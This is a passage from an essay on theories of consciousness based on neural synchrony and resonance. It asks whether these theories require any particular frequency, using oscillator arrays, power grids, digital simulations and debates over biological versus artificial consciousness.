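1. It represents the thing by means of oscillations in electric potential.
2. Perceptual systems and enough higher cognitive systems represent the thing, and their coupling keeps them in synchrony.

According to Yates, a person consciously sees an apple when the visual areas that represent its colour and shape lock with areas that classify it as food or plan to pick it up. Global workspace theory requires only that the information be available to those other areas, not that they be synchronized with the visual areas at the time.

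Yates sees no reason why the oscillators have to be neurons. In his view, a neuron responds only to changes in its membrane potential, so how another neuron produced its signal makes no difference to it. He concludes that coupled silicon networks could meet both conditions, and that consciousness ought to emerge in them spontaneously. But neurons influence each other in other ways too. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, quotes Ned Block's examples of transmitters that spread slowly through the fluid around cells and direct junctions through which many kinds of molecule pass. Yates could reply that these influences don't matter to consciousness, but he would need a separate argument for that. He calls the theory a sketch that is probably too simple to be correct.

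### A relation between sender and receiver

Yates mentions that gamma synchrony is typically about 40 Hz, but he doesn't require any particular frequency. He relies on communication through coherence, in which signals have to arrive when the receiving group is most excitable. If both groups oscillate at the same frequency f and signals take time τ to arrive, the sender has to be ahead of the receiver by fτ cycles, ignoring whole cycles. This lead is a fifth of a cycle both for a 5-millisecond delay at 40 Hz and for a 0.2-nanosecond delay at 1 GHz.

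The two frequencies need not be equal either. Volleys from a 20 Hz sender can arrive at every second peak of a 40 Hz receiver's excitability. With a 40 Hz sender and a 50 Hz receiver, each volley arrives a quarter of a cycle later in the receiver's rhythm than the one before, so only one in four arrives at a peak. Every volley can arrive at a peak only if the receiver's frequency is a whole multiple of the sender's.

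The receiver must also recover between volleys. A neuron can't recover a billion times a second, but a circuit whose inhibition decays 25 million times faster can. Yates's requirement therefore specifies how frequency must relate to delays and recovery times, while the actual frequency in hertz depends on the properties of the particular components.

### Clocks, power grids and seizures

If phase locking at any frequency were enough, far too many things would be conscious. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens found that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam settled into swinging half a cycle apart. In a laser, many atoms emit light in phase at hundreds of trillions of hertz. The generators of the continental European power grid rotate in synchrony from Portugal to Turkey, and oscillator chips lock at frequencies from kilohertz to gigahertz.

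The power grid is also a problem for the absolute-frequency view, because it oscillates at 50 Hz and a requirement of 30 to 100 Hz wouldn't exclude it. Yates's requirement of oscillations in electric potential would exclude the clocks but not the grid. That requirement is also hard to justify. If neurons don't matter because only their changes in potential affect other neurons, then potential shouldn't matter either in a mechanical network whose parts respond only to each other's movements.

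Kraikivski allows even more. He proposes that any kind of system experiences a percept while the relations among its processes match the percept's structure. For the processes to match a row of points in space, each has to equal a weighted sum of all the others, with weights proportional to the square of the distance between the points. With two points, one solution is a pair of processes that oscillate half a cycle apart, as Huygens's clocks did. His equations contain no fixed unit of time, so a cycle could last a second or a nanosecond.

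Kraikivski could exclude the clocks by arguing that a real system should learn its couplings from stimuli. But he set the couplings in his own model by hand. Also, if learning is essential, a system's history matters as well as its present pattern of oscillation.

Epileptic seizures raise a similar problem within the brain, as they do for general resonance theory. Yates answers that synchrony is not enough, because the synchronized circuits also have to represent something perceived and do higher cognitive work. He gives the same answer about gamma synchrony under anaesthesia. This is plausible for seizures, since neurons in a seizure fire with its rhythm rather than in response to what the person sees or hears. The masked-word experiment fits his view that synchrony is also needed, because the brain processed the unseen words without the burst of long-distance gamma synchrony.

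A better test case would be an unconscious brain in which visual areas still represented a stimulus and were phase-locked with higher areas that still functioned. The mice whose visual gamma response stayed coherent under isoflurane come closer to this than seizures do, but their response would be evidence against Yates only if the coherence involved areas still doing higher cognitive work.

### Resonance between expectation and input

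Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory requires a particular kind of exchange between brain areas. *Resonant Cholinergic Dynamics in Cognitive and Motor Decision-Making* describes it roughly as follows:

1. An input activates a pattern of features, such as "red" and "round".
2. The features activate a category, such as "apple".
3. The category sends back an expectation of the features an apple should have.
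4. If the expectation is similar enough to the input, the matching features reactivate the category, which reactivates them in turn.

This loop is the resonance. It binds the features to the category, and the resulting state can become conscious. That state may be a synchronous oscillation or a stable equilibrium, in which activity stays constant. A constant state has no frequency, so the theory can't require one.

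Grossberg requires that if the resonance oscillates, the activities keep the same order from most to least active. If "red" is more active than "round" at the start of the cycle, it must stay more active as both rise and fall. Oscillations that reverse the order could instead support a travelling wave or an epileptic seizure. Two seizing areas could therefore keep a fixed phase difference and still fail this condition.

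Resonance isn't sufficient for consciousness either. *The resonant brain* gives the example of loops between the hippocampus and a neighbouring area that stabilize what an animal has learned about places. On this theory, these loops can't become conscious because they contain no detectors for features of the outside world or for internal states such as emotions.

Other theorists, including McFadden as well as Moyal and colleagues, think a pattern has to vary to support much experience. A power grid doesn't meet Grossberg's condition, and it doesn't meet this one either, because its operators try to keep its rhythm constant.

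### A gigahertz array that recognizes patterns

An oscillator array built to recognize images is a harder case than a power grid. Suppose it has 26 oscillators, as many as the largest CMOS array described earlier, all running near 1 GHz. Each receives one pixel of an image, and its natural frequency shifts in proportion to how much that pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in a stored image. If the shifts are small, the coupling between the oscillators overcomes them and the array locks. A detector measures the strength of the combined signal and reports a match.

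Whether the locked array represents anything depends on the theory of representation. Yates uses the philosopher Michael Tye's account as an example. On that account, a state represents something if, under ideal conditions, it occurs when and because that thing is present, so the array's locking represents a match. On Robert Cummins's account, a structure represents whatever has the same structure. The array fits this account reasonably well too, because an oscillator whose pixel makes it faster settles further ahead of the others, so the phases preserve the pattern of differences.

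| Condition | Does the array meet it? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes, in a minimal sense | Nothing, on Tye's account |
| Synchrony with higher systems | No. The detector only measures the result | Oscillating networks that classify, remember or plan, and lock with the array |
| Selective coupling | No. All 26 oscillators influence each other equally | A receiver that can lock with this array while ignoring another |
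| Changing patterns | Barely. The detector distinguishes only locked from unlocked | A way to use the many possible patterns of phase |
| Resonance between expectation and input | No. The stored image acts as an expectation, but no category sends it | A loop in which category and features reactivate each other |
| Sensory or emotional features | Only if the images come from a sensor such as a camera | A camera, if the images come from a file |

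Changing patterns would be the easiest of these to improve. If each oscillator could settle into one of two opposite phases, as in an Ising machine, 26 oscillators would have about 34 million distinct patterns of relative phase. Synchrony with higher systems would be the hardest, because it requires whole networks that use the image.

All the missing parts could run at gigahertz frequencies if the delays between them were short enough. Slowing the array to 40 Hz would not help it meet any of the conditions.

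But a fairly small machine might meet all of these conditions, and many people would doubt that it had any experience. Yates doesn't say how many higher systems are enough. He thinks that even two groups of oscillators might represent something consciously to some degree, and that consciousness is probably common in nature. Hunt and Schooler go further and welcome the fact that resonance occurs in both living and non-living things. Anyone who thinks these views attribute consciousness too widely needs a condition that excludes small machines. It is hard to see how a minimum or maximum frequency could do that, since small machines can run at any speed.

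### Rhythms and numbers that represent rhythms

A digital computer could simulate the array without containing anything that oscillates as the array does. It would store each oscillator's phase as a number and repeatedly apply a rule such as

new phase = old phase + Δt × (natural frequency + pull from the other oscillators)

where Δt is a short step of simulated time. When two simulated oscillators lock, the difference between two stored numbers stops changing. The processor may update the numbers one after another, and nothing in it has to swing back and forth once per simulated cycle. The programmer decides whether a step represents a nanosecond or a millisecond. In the physical array, by contrast, an engineer can measure the frequency with an oscilloscope.

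The computer has a real gigahertz rhythm, because a clock signal keeps its circuits in step. But the clock ticks the same way whatever program is running, so its rhythm doesn't represent anything in the simulation. On Yates's theory, only the physical array, not the simulation, meets the condition of representing by means of oscillations.

Godfrey-Smith bases his doubts about computer consciousness on the same distinction. He thinks that experience depends on both signals between individual cells and electrical rhythms that span large parts of the brain. A program can represent these rhythms, but he argues that representing them is different from physically having them. One of his reasons is that experience includes many things at once, such as an object of attention, a mood, background sounds and the feel of the body. A large-scale rhythm that many influences modulate together seems well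 suited to explain this. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the rhythm has to be physical, because many influences can also modulate a simulated rhythm together.

In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith also argues against the idea of a perfect functional copy. If an operation takes a millisecond longer in a silicon copy, he says, the copy is doing something slightly different, so functional similarity comes in degrees. By this standard the imagined fast copy is far from a perfect duplicate, because every process in it takes much less time, even though its parts stay synchronized. Godfrey-Smith infers that replacing neurons one by one could gradually change a person's experience or make it fade. However, he doesn't argue that a uniform change of speed would remove experience, and his example of a single delayed operation involves a change in relative timing, which also matters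 on the relational view.

Ned Block put another objection to Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights and other sources constantly expose us to flicker, which might disturb the brain's rhythms, so if those rhythms mattered much, flicker should have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. One possible answer is that flicker adds a rhythm to visual areas but leaves most of the relations between brain areas intact. Someone who thinks the pattern matters could give this answer, but they would need evidence about what ordinary flicker does to long-distance synchrony.

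### Biological computation

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru make a related case, which they summarize in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They think brains do compute, but in a way that differs from digital computers in three respects:

- **Hybrid:** discrete events, such as spikes, and continuous processes, such as changing voltages, shape each other.
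- **Scale-inseparable:** no clean boundary separates the algorithm from the physical parts that carry it out. Ion channels, cells, circuits and whole-brain activity all affect each other.
- **Metabolically grounded:** limited energy shapes which activity is possible and how the brain is organized.

Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, distinguish simulating such a system from building one. A digital computer represents continuous change as a series of steps, while in a brain the time of the computation is physical time. They don't restrict consciousness to living tissue, and suggest that neuromorphic, fluid or field-based hardware might have the right organization. They describe their three conditions as necessary at best, so a machine that met them all might still not be conscious.

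Milinkovic supports the second condition with measurements of how strongly the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. The dependence was lower under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon than in wakefulness, but it was also lower in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams. Either the measure tracks something other than consciousness, such as wakefulness, or consciousness can persist despite a substantial drop in the measure. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects more generally that Milinkovic and Aru have not fully established why these features should make up consciousness, since they might just be how biology produces it.

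### The functionalist reply

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness. They argue that a critic has to name a causal structure that matters to consciousness and that the simulation lacks.

They compare structures by asking what would happen if someone intervened on each internal part of a system. Suppose an experimenter pushes one oscillator in the physical array ahead by 30 degrees, and the others adjust over the next few cycles. If changing the corresponding number in the simulation makes the other numbers adjust in the same way, that part of the causal structure is the same. A film of the array fails this test because altering one frame doesn't change the next. The simulated states must also be real differences in the machine that affect what it does, not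 just labels an observer has chosen.

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of structure, any system with the same structure has the same consciousness-related properties. As they acknowledge, the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. They leave open whether an ordinary computer has the right structure, and they accept that continuous dynamics, electromagnetic fields or metabolism would have to be included if consciousness depends on them.

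Godfrey-Smith, like Milinkovic and Aru, has met part of the challenge by naming structures that ordinary computers lack. None of them has yet shown that consciousness needs these structures. Functionalists have not proved that it can do without them either, because their argument assumes that the right causal organization is enough.

The dispute also matters less for a physical oscillator array than for a simulated one. Campero and colleagues point out that if consciousness required analog processing, digital computers could not be conscious, but neuromorphic machines still might be. They also regard oscillations as compatible with computational functionalism. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) likewise recommends judging analog and neuromorphic hardware separately from digital machines.

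### Material, shape and scale

None of these objections to computers includes a required frequency. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Godfrey-Smith thinks material matters in practice, if not in principle, because important functional details depend on it. Godfrey-Smith himself says suitable hardware would need something like cell membranes, and parts whose sizes and shapes affect how its rhythms persist.

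Size and shape do influence frequency, but they don't determine it alone. The lowest note of a string of length L, in which waves travel at speed v, has the frequency

f = v/(2L)

If waves traveled a million times faster along a string, the string would vibrate in the same shape at a million times the frequency. If the brain's rhythms depend on its geometry in a similar way, hardware with faster waves could have the same spatial patterns at higher frequencies.

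Energy could limit speed more directly. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If the imagined copy used the same energy per cycle, it would need 500 million watts, roughly the output of a large power station. But because each cycle would have the same energy as in the brain, energy could constrain the copy's organization just as tightly. Milinkovic and Aru say explicitly that their point about metabolism is not that more energy would let the same computation run faster.

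An accelerated chip such as BrainScaleS-2 meets some of these demands, because its neurons combine continuous voltages with discrete spikes. But its designers did not build it to sustain diffuse electrical rhythms, and it has no metabolism. Slowing its oscillations from 40 kHz to 40 Hz would not add diffuse rhythms or a metabolism.
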